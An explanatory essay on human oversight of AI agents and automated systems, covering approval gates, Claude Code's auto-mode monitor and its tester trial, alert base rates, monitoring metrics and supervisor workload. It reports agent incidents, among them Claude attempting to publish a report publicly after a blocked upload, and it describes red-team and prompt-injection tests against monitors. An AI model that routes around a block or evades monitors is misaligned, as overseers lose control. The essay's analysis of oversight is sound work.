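Waymo's remote assistance can be seen as human-on-the-loop oversight. Its cars drive without waiting for human approval, but they send questions to human agents and receive advice, which fits Hobbs and Li's definition of having a person on the loop. If an agent tells a car that the left lane is open and the car takes it, the agent has intervened by changing what the car does. Agents are on duty at all hours, and Axios describes them as "overseeing" the fleet.

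The other answer is that a person who waits for questions isn't supervising anything. An agent who advises only on request cannot stop a car that hasn't requested help, and the driving system can reject the advice it does request. By Baum and Laux's test, the agent is out of the loop between requests. A request may bring the agent fully into the loop. May Mobility, for example, says in its reply that its agents can approve choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, which is an approval gate if the vehicle cannot make such choices without them.

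Zoox's reply supports both answers. The company, which runs driverless taxis, says its remote staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. Zoox also watches how busy the staff are and will reduce the number of available taxis if necessary. It intervenes in the fleet this way without a request from a car, although that doesn't mean anyone is watching how a particular car drives.

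The second answer seems right for the individual agent. Someone who learns of a problem only when the car reports it is a source of advice, as Fong proposed, rather than a supervisor. A company can still have on-the-loop oversight if somebody else watches the fleet and can take a car out of service without waiting for a request. Engineers who review the logs and change the software are on the loop only in Baum and Laux's looser sense, because they can prevent only future mistakes.

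## The case for fixed stopping points and automatic monitors

While a system is working, its supervisor may not notice a problem, and the system may not detect that it needs help. Some designers therefore want a person to decide beforehand which actions need a check, and software to enforce that decision every time.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to free up space on a server. The agent finds a large folder that looks like old backups and deletes it, but the folder held the only copy of a customer database. The agent had no doubts about the folder, so it didn't ask, and the user was reading email and didn't notice. A rule requiring a person's approval for any deletion on that server would have stopped the agent, however confident it was.

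Such a rule can work through an approval gate, which always waits for a person, or an automatic monitor, which may run for days without involving anyone. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by Unless, a company that sells customer-service agents, states the view plainly: oversight means setting a boundary in advance, not approving every action.

### Which actions should wait for approval

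Gates take time, so the list of actions that need approval has to be short. For example, if an agent takes 400 actions in an hour and a person needs 10 seconds to approve each one, approving them all would take 67 minutes, longer than the work itself. Approving only the four riskiest would take 40 seconds. The problem grows when one person runs several agents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes review of every command as the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

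The usual candidates for a fixed stopping point are actions that are irreversible, are costly, or reach someone outside the organisation. Irreversibility is probably the best reason to require one, because if a programmer can undo an action, checking it the next morning is soon enough.

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) gives some evidence of where people put human approval steps in practice. Macedo classified by hand the 50 entries in a public catalogue of "loops", which are reusable specifications that give a coding agent a goal, a way to check its work and a rule for stopping. Eighteen entries (36%) include a human approval step, mostly before actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that affect a system in live use. Only one entry relies on a person as the main check that the work is right, while 70% rely on automatic tests or fixed rules. The people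 who wrote these loops seem to want humans to approve risky steps rather than judge quality. But only one researcher classified the entries, the catalogue is not a random sample, and a written approval step doesn't show that anyone reads what they approve.

Fixed stopping points can also work without any judgement about danger. Macedo recommends a spending limit and a detector that stops the agent after several rounds without progress, and insists that running out of budget must never count as success. The detector will stop an agent that keeps failing the same test, even if it doesn't ask for help.

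A list describes what an action looks like, but the harm often depends on the circumstances. Sending code to a repository, for example, is routine if the repository is private but leaks the code if it is public. A list can also be easy to get around by accident. If an agent needs approval to use the delete command but may run any Python program, it can delete files from Python without approval.

### When, who, what and where

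*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* divides the design of a gate into four decisions. These decisions arise, for example, when a purchasing agent is about to pay a supplier €40,000.

- "When" is the condition that brings in a person, such as any payment above €10,000, low confidence in the model's output, or a case unlike those it has handled before.
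- "Who" is a role, not a named individual. The software looks up which manager is responsible for this budget today, so the gate still works after a reorganisation.
- "What" is the kind of involvement. The manager may have to approve or reject the payment, may add a correction, or may only see it in a log.
- "Where" is the channel. An urgent payment goes to the manager's phone, and one due next month can go to email.

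Separate software, shared by all the organisation's agents, then runs the gate. The agent sends it the proposed payment, the relevant facts and the criteria for approval. If the criteria don't require a person, the software can answer by itself. Otherwise it finds the manager, passes on the request and returns the manager's answer, which may be to approve, reject or defer. Each answer also records whether a person or the software decided, whereas this is unclear when a veto window passes without a response.

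Keeping the rules in one place lets an organisation change the €10,000 limit once instead of in every agent. The paper doesn't test whether this design prevents mistakes, though. The agent starts the approval request, so an agent that misreads the amount may never do so. It would be safer for the bank connection to refuse any large payment that lacks approval. A confidence threshold has a similar flaw, because it relies on the system's judgement of itself, which fixed rules were supposed to replace. A payment can usually wait until a manager is available, but a drone in the air needs a safe fallback if nobody responds in time.

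The paper also proposes loosening the gates over time. If people keep approving similar actions, the organisation may be able to automate them. This is sensible if people read the requests before approving them. But the record looks the same when they approve requests unread, and the organisation then removes a gate based on approvals that involved no review.

### How the monitor in Claude Code works

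By default, Claude Code asked users to approve almost everything it did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users were approving 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks off, and 43% of active command-line users had rules that let the agent run languages such as Python freely, which amounts to allowing nearly any command.

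Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) concludes that users pay less attention to each approval prompt as they see more of them, an effect known as approval fatigue. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

In August 2026 the company replaced the prompts with an automatic monitor called auto mode for most individual and team subscribers. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, checks each action before it runs and is meant to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

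The monitor has information that a simple list lacks. It checks whether there are unsaved changes before a command that could discard them, and whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there. A few actions follow fixed rules regardless of context. For example, the classifier should never approve sending secrets or private code outside, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

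Anthropic describes three actions by Claude that the monitor stopped during use by its own staff. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The second case suggests that telling a blocked agent to find another route is risky, because the new route can be worse. The monitor has to check each attempt separately, and an agent that makes enough attempts may find one that the monitor misses.

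A sandbox avoids this by isolating the agent from anything important. Anthropic separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. A monitor reduces the likelihood, and a sandbox limits the damage without needing to evaluate individual actions. Anthropic found that the drawback is upkeep, because someone must configure each new capability. Still, a monitor that misses one dangerous command in ten is much easier to accept if the worst result is a lost scratch file.

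### The trial with 1,053 testers

The best evidence for preferring a monitor to a person comes from a trial that Anthropic ran before making the change. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

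The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other cells in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through (second column), or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands the monitor missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a person clicking through the same stream of prompts would add very little as a backup.

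Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while the monitor's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' misses, because even near the start they approved more than four out of five of these commands.

The gap may be smaller elsewhere. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a programmer might look harder at a command that could destroy a month's work. Anthropic makes the monitor and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The trial also tested one dangerous prompt among many routine ones, which is a poor model of a stopping point that comes up only twice a week. In ordinary use, people rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of single permission requests, so they evidently think harder about some questions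 than others. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and the 39% therefore doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one. Macedo, citing earlier research, warns that users trust plausible plans too easily and wants the checkpoint on the irreversible step itself.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion as the trial but is weaker. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

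Outside testers tried to defeat the monitor. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also fell on a set that Anthropic never saw. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on the latest Claude models with no permission checks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the models themselves account for most of this resistance. The effect of a monitor is easier to see in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and about 6% with OpenAI's automatic review switched on.

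Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the trial if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows what is at stake, although nobody in the trial worked under those conditions.

### Why most alerts can be false

A monitor that catches 89% of dangerous actions must also avoid flagging harmless ones. Harmless actions are far more common, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms (the base-rate problem).

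The following inputs are illustrative. Agents take a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The monitor catches 89 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the remaining 999,900, which is 9,999 actions. Then

*share of alerts that are real = 89 / (89 + 9,999) = 0.9%.*

A supervisor would find one real danger in about every 113 alerts. At a minute per alert, checking them all would take 168 hours.

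The trial doesn't show how serious this is in practice, because it measured only responses to planted dangerous commands. But in its March post, Anthropic reported that the monitor wrongly flagged about 0.4% of actions in the company's internal traffic. At that rate, the example would still produce about 4,000 false alerts, and only about 2% of all alerts would be real. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic cites this as a sign that the monitor is useful, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

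False alarms take up much less time when a monitor blocks the action than when it alerts a supervisor. If a coding agent can find another way to do a harmless task, a wrong block wastes a few seconds of computing. Over a million actions, false alarms from a monitor that only alerts would occupy a supervisor for a month. But blocking can also be dangerous, since a monitor that wrongly stops a drone from swerving may cause the crash it was meant to prevent.

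Making the monitor better at catching danger hardly helps with the alerts, as the table shows. All its figures are illustrative and rounded.

| Arrangement | Alerts | Real dangers among them | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor on everything | 10,088 | 89 | 0.9% |
| The same, but it catches all 100 | 10,099 | 100 | 1% |
| The same, but it wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,089 | 89 | 8% |
| Alerts only for the riskiest tier | 179 | 80 | 45% |
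| A second check on every alert | 180 | 80 | 44% |

Tiers raise the base rate of dangerous actions among those that can trigger an alert. The fourth row assumes that 10,000 of the million actions are irreversible or external, that these include 90 of the 100 dangerous ones, and that the monitor alerts a person only about this tier. A supervisor now has three hours of alerts instead of 168, and almost half are real. The ten dangerous actions in the lower tier raise no alert, so the organisation needs some other protection against them, such as a sandbox. Actions in a still smaller tier can go straight to an approval gate, whether or not the monitor would flag them. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, recommends a short list of this kind, along with fewer approval requests overall and a second check by a different system.

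The last row shows what that second check could do if another system reviewed each of the 10,088 alerts and passed on 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. Because it examines about 1% of all actions, the second system can be slower and more thorough than the first. But these figures hold only if the two systems make different mistakes. If the second is a copy of the first with the same information, it will tend to repeat the same false alarms. Macedo similarly argues that when agents grade their own work, their scores can rise while the quality doesn't, and recommends using a separate model or a fixed test to check it.

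An organisation can also block an action if either of two monitors flags it. This catches more dangers but produces the false alarms of both monitors, so it suits blocking better than alerting.

### How to tell whether a monitor works

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish figures on how well they oversee the agents working on their own systems. The figures are coverage (the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor), review latency (how long a review takes), and the escalation rate. One reason for the proposal, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), is that agents now hand out dozens of tasks to other agents.

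Park (2026) reports in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the results, that Anthropic's coverage was 100% in August 2026. The monitors blocked 0.002% of actions, and people carried out about 50 reviews a week. About 30,000 agents were active at the same time on the company's busiest internal platform alone. In this form of oversight, people see almost nothing directly and depend on the monitor to select what they see.

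A block rate of 0.002% is 20 actions in a million. Even if every block was a mistake, the rate of wrongful blocks is far below the 1% in the illustrative example, so a monitor can run at a large scale without constantly stopping work. The block rate is much weaker evidence of safety, because it doesn't show how many actions were dangerous. The monitors may be catching every dangerous action if there are 20 in a million, but they are missing at least 80 if there are 100. Full coverage means that a monitor examined every action, but it may still have misjudged some.

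People therefore have to check what the monitor allowed. Reviewing a random sample works well for common errors but badly for rare ones. In the illustrative million actions, 11 of the nearly 990,000 that the monitor doesn't flag are dangerous. A reviewer who checks 1,000 unflagged actions at random has about a 1% chance of finding even one of the 11. Drawing most of the sample from irreversible or external actions improves the odds, but finding no dangerous actions would still prove little.

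Planting known dangers is more informative. If testers insert 100 dangerous actions and the monitor stops 89, they can estimate its catch rate without waiting for real accidents, provided that the planted actions resemble real ones. Park writes that to verify Anthropic's figures, outsiders would need, among other things, a published detection rate for known misbehaviour and independent attempts by a third party to get past the monitors. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would have to repeat such tests regularly, because monitors can weaken as agents grow more capable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are already weakening, some faster than they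 expected.

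## The case that supervisors cannot do the job they are given

Supervisors who watch, answer requests or approve risky actions must all be ready for hard decisions. Sceptics argue that automation makes them less ready. The argument predates AI agents. Bainbridge (1983) made it in *Ironies of Automation* about industrial plants where a computer handles normal operation and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong.

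### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the engineers didn't know how to automate, which often include the hardest cases, and may get little help with them.

Automation also removes the practice that would prepare the operator for those cases. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the plant swings around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent long enough watching the computer may handle the plant like a beginner. The operator also takes over only when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would lack this experience.

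Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing before taking over. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who gets an alert from one of ten drones may have only seconds to do the same.

A company installs a computer because it controls the plant better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called the monitor's job an "impossible task" when the computer was chosen because human judgement wasn't good enough. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. An autopilot may keep a drone with a failing motor flying straight by giving the other motors more power, so the supervisor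 sees nothing wrong until those motors have no power to spare.

### Why people approve without reading

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that current agents are hard to oversee and that long use erodes the skills that oversight requires.

People using an agent are trying to do their own work while judging plans, tool calls and explanations that arrive faster than they can read them. To answer an approval prompt properly, they have to keep in mind the agent's goal, what it has already done and what the proposed step will make possible. Most prompts are harmless, so users learn that approving is usually safe and develop approval fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes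 skipping review under time pressure.

More prompts can therefore make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models human attention as a limited budget, contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds and approves a malicious action buried among them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the riskiest actions include three-quarters of the dangerous ones. A fresh reviewer who sees only those might catch 80% of the dangerous actions among them, or 60% of the total. A tired reviewer who sees every action might catch only 10% of the total. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind's researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

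Rest wouldn't solve the whole problem, because some prompts don't contain the information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a Python set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may be in the agent's earlier steps. Emailing a spreadsheet is harmless unless the agent filled it with customer records ten steps before.

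Letting people write their own rules doesn't necessarily help either. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), rules written by users blocked less overreach than ordinary human-in-the-loop approval did. Agents working under these rules carried out 148 actions that overstepped the task. Users had approved 133 of them after their own rules made the agent ask, and the other 15 ran automatically.

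Reviewing finished work is also hard. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers rarely watched an agent work, possibly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Afterwards, they struggled with code they hadn't written. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. Many took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and the interviews date from July and August 2025, so these examples of how review goes wrong can't be used to estimate how often it does.

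Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agents will learn to produce more output like that. The prediction is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

### Do supervisors lose their skills?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly tested whether doctors perform worse without AI after they have used it. In that study, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so the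 drop could reflect a different mix of patients or a seasonal change.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after AI use. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used the AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. The seven less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but showed no lasting gain or loss after adjustment for differences between patients.

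The Norwegian result is good evidence that skill loss isn't inevitable, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%. The AI hadn't measurably improved their detection, so they may never have come to rely on it. Doctors in both studies also still handled the instrument and searched the screen themselves, which gave them far more practice than someone who only approves an agent's work gets.

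*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. This would be partly reassuring for pilots, since Bainbridge expected their manual skills to fade too. It would be worse news for people who supervise software agents, because almost all of their work is diagnosing problems and deciding what to do.

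*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked a simulated AI for help did worse once it was gone. Their later skill depended more on how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves than on how many times they had asked for help. The experiment covered only short-term learning on one kind of puzzle.

### Is the job impossible or badly designed?

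Someone who says human oversight doesn't work may mean that it fails in principle, that it fails as organisations now design it, or that it puts responsibility on the wrong person.

The remedies in Bainbridge's paper suggest that whether a person can supervise a plant depends on how fast a failure develops and what happens when the machine stops, which is a narrower claim than the phrase "impossible task" seems to imply. If shutting the plant down is simple and cheap, the computer should do it automatically. If a failure leaves several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. If it leaves only seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

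A supervisor also doesn't have to be better than the machine at its task if they have information it lacks, such as where the victim entered the river. The claim in principle is much stronger when the supervisor has the same information as the machine and worse judgement, which will be true of more tasks as agents improve.

There is better evidence for the claim about current design, and the best reply to it is to change the supervisor's job. Mitchell and colleagues propose changes for both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Developers can ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's, so that its answer doesn't anchor theirs. At a high-stakes approval, the software can prompt reviewers to state what evidence would change their minds. It can also group related changes into one review and automatically check anything that needs no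 judgement.

Organisations can limit how long people supervise without a break, rotate them between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. The person who approves an agent's work should understand it and shouldn't benefit from its approval. Managers can check whether reviewers spend as little time on complicated actions as on simple ones, which would suggest they have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this check is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may try to improve the measurement instead of the oversight.

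Training on simulated failures is the most direct remedy for lack of practice. Bainbridge observed that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because they give people the fewest chances to learn on the job. A supervisor who faces one real emergency in two years could face four simulated ones a month, or 96 over the same period. But no simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general methods, such as how to work out which of two conflicting readings is wrong. Bainbridge also suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly during each shift.

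Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, and giving those who don't a break or retraining. Bainbridge warned against something similar, because people who see a computer fail more often will stop trusting it. One way to avoid this would be to tell reviewers, as soon as they have answered, that the error was planted, so that they don't blame the agent.

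Some developers are already redesigning the work. Those in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) put more effort into planning, shared the checking with agents and turned their instructions into reusable rules. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred to check in at key milestones. Planning with an agent also keeps people thinking about the problem, which may protect their skills. But neither finding shows that these developers catch more errors, and Mitchell and colleagues don't test their proposals together. They also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so a company that adds these checks may lose customers to one that doesn't.

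### Who takes the blame

A supervisor who can't prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. The University of Michigan researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), and argues that they rely on people for oversight that the evidence suggests they can't provide. He argues that the policies also give agencies false confidence to adopt flawed algorithms, and make it easier for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm.

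The damage done by a policy of ineffective human review depends on what an agency would do without the policy. If it would use the algorithm anyway, a reviewer who catches one error in ten is better than none. But if a bad algorithm is acceptable only because humans are supposed to review its decisions, the policy causes harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then get approval through public review before adopting the algorithm.

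Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how operators take the blame for accidents over which they had limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, an operator who serves as a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank that operators used to estimate it stayed full. The operators concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage that helped start the accident and had kept the reactor running.

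In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled and its wings no longer produced enough lift. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

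The operators made mistakes in both cases, and the Air France pilots initially had enough height to recover. Elish argues that news coverage concentrated on those mistakes and paid much less attention to the decisions of designers and managers. This can be true even if the operators were at fault.

The best reply is that somebody has to answer for what a machine does, and Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines can't be. Removing the supervisor wouldn't automatically shift the blame to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer can be blamed even when there is an operator. This happened in the 1980s after the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The technician's screen had indicated that no dose had been delivered, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the software.

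Blaming supervisors only for what they can control requires evidence of what a person in their position could have done. Elish notes that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. They could instead test whether ordinary pilots can take over in that time. The same kind of test would help with software agents. More than four in five testers in the Claude Code trial approved a clearly dangerous command, so a company that disciplines an employee for doing the same is punishing a mistake that most people would have made.

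## How many systems one person can supervise

Researchers have reported that one person can manage from one aircraft to more than 100 drones and ground vehicles. The figures differ partly because the people in the studies were doing different jobs. Someone who only checks for engine faults can cover many more drones than someone who also plans their missions and aims their cameras. An estimate for a particular job has to start with how often each system needs the person and for how long.

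### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can leave a system alone before its performance drops below a set standard. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person must then attend to it to bring it back up. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine the two into the share of a person's time that one robot takes up:

*attention demand = IT / (NT + IT).*

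Suppose a search drone works well for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. It takes up 2 minutes in every 12, or a sixth of the supervisor's time. The rest is free, and Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, describe a trend towards using such free time to manage more robots. While the first drone works alone for 10 minutes, the supervisor can help five others for 2 minutes each, which makes six in all. Fan-out is therefore

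*(NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1 = 10/2 + 1 = 6.*

Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but a change that improves one may worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the person has less free time than before. Neglect time can also rise just because a robot drives more slowly. If it stops at every obstacle, it will need help less often at a lower speed, but it will also take longer to arrive.

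Neglect time also depends on the supervisor. In Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, people often saw that a robot was heading into a dead end and stepped in before the robot detected a problem. Someone who doesn't trust the robot will step in even sooner, so fan-out for the same robot can vary between supervisors.

Interaction time is harder to measure, because most of it is thinking, and an observer can't tell whether a person looking at a screen is working on a robot's problem or daydreaming. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, avoid this problem by measuring fan-out directly and calculating the interaction effort from it. One way to measure fan-out is to keep adding robots until the results stop improving, which is realistic but takes many trials. Another is to give people more robots than they can use and count, at intervals, how many are working to standard. Both methods can underestimate how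 many robots a person could handle if the task limits how many are useful. For example, a third robot doesn't help in a search with only two targets.

### Adding the time that systems spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that every drone gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT), during which a vehicle performs below standard and nobody is helping it. A vehicle may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because the supervisor hasn't realised that anything is wrong. Their version of the formula is

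*fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.*

If each drone in the example waits 3 minutes for help, fan-out falls from 6 to 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3, even though the drones are just as capable and the supervisor works just as fast once help begins.

The formula counts a drone's waiting time as time the supervisor is busy, even though a supervisor who hasn't noticed the drone's problem may be free to help another. Cummings and Mitchell count it because the supervisor should have been helping during the wait, so the waiting term is probably best read as a penalty for slow help. They offer the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as an exact prediction.

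To see how large the penalty might be, they used a simulation in which a person supervised four military drones sent to destroy air-defence targets. The drones started with planned routes. The supervisor changed the plan when something unexpected happened, and in some cases armed and fired the weapons by hand. The supervisor could also ask to postpone a strike, but waiting made approval less likely. A request made 15 minutes before the strike's deadline would almost certainly be approved, but one made at the last moment had no chance.

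Including the waits caused by the supervisor cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because of lost situation awareness. Capacity fell by 36% even under management by exception, where the drones act unless the supervisor steps in. This approach removes much of the queue of decisions, but the supervisor still has to notice when something has gone wrong. Since the simulation always had four drones, it gives only indirect evidence about the waits a supervisor would cause with eight or ten.

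### Why performance falls before the supervisor is fully busy

Waiting time grows with the number of systems, so the 3-minute wait in the example can't be right for every number of drones. If each drone needed exactly 2 minutes of help after exactly 10 minutes alone, six could take turns and none would have to wait. In practice, two will sometimes need help at once, so one has to wait. At other times none will need help, but the supervisor can't use that idle time to shorten later waits.

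In the table below, the two times still average 10 and 2 minutes, but both vary randomly, following exponential distributions as in simple queueing models. The table includes only waits caused by the supervisor being busy with another drone. The last column shows the result of Cummings and Mitchell's formula for each wait.

| Drones | Time the supervisor is busy | Average wait | Drones working to standard, on average | Fan-out with that wait |
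|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 minutes | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 minutes | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 minutes | 4.6 | 2.4 |

With six drones, the average wait is almost 3 minutes, even though the supervisor is idle nearly a fifth of the time. Using that wait to calculate fan-out gives about three. But three drones would wait less than a minute each, which gives a fan-out above four. The calculated fan-out matches the number of drones at four, so four is the better estimate for this example if the supervisor notices every problem immediately. Going from six drones to eight raises the average number working by about 0.5 and nearly doubles the average wait.

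Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the table, the supervisor passes 70% between four and five drones. Queues are only part of the explanation. Each robot also becomes harder to help as the number of robots grows, because the supervisor has to remember what each one was doing, what it can do and which mode its controls are in. Olsen and Goodrich therefore expect each interaction to take more effort as robots are added.

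Faster automation can also add to the operator's work. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, describe an earlier experiment in which software proposed new plans for a group of unmanned vehicles at different rates. Rapid replanning could overload the operator and worsen the overall results.

People can also be slow to recognise that they have too many systems. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people sent simulated robots into a maze-like building to collect up to 22 objects in 8 minutes. To pick up an object, the person had to find a named city on a map, which represented the effort of searching a camera image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end. Everyone did the task with two, four, six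 and eight robots.

The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, but losses rose with each increase in team size, so teams of four to six scored best. People with eight robots could have left two outside and done about as well as with six, but only three people did so. Most sent in too many, then spent the last minute hurrying robots out before they had collected anything. Supervisors may therefore be overconfident when an organisation asks whether they can take on more systems.

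### From a few drones to a hundred vehicles

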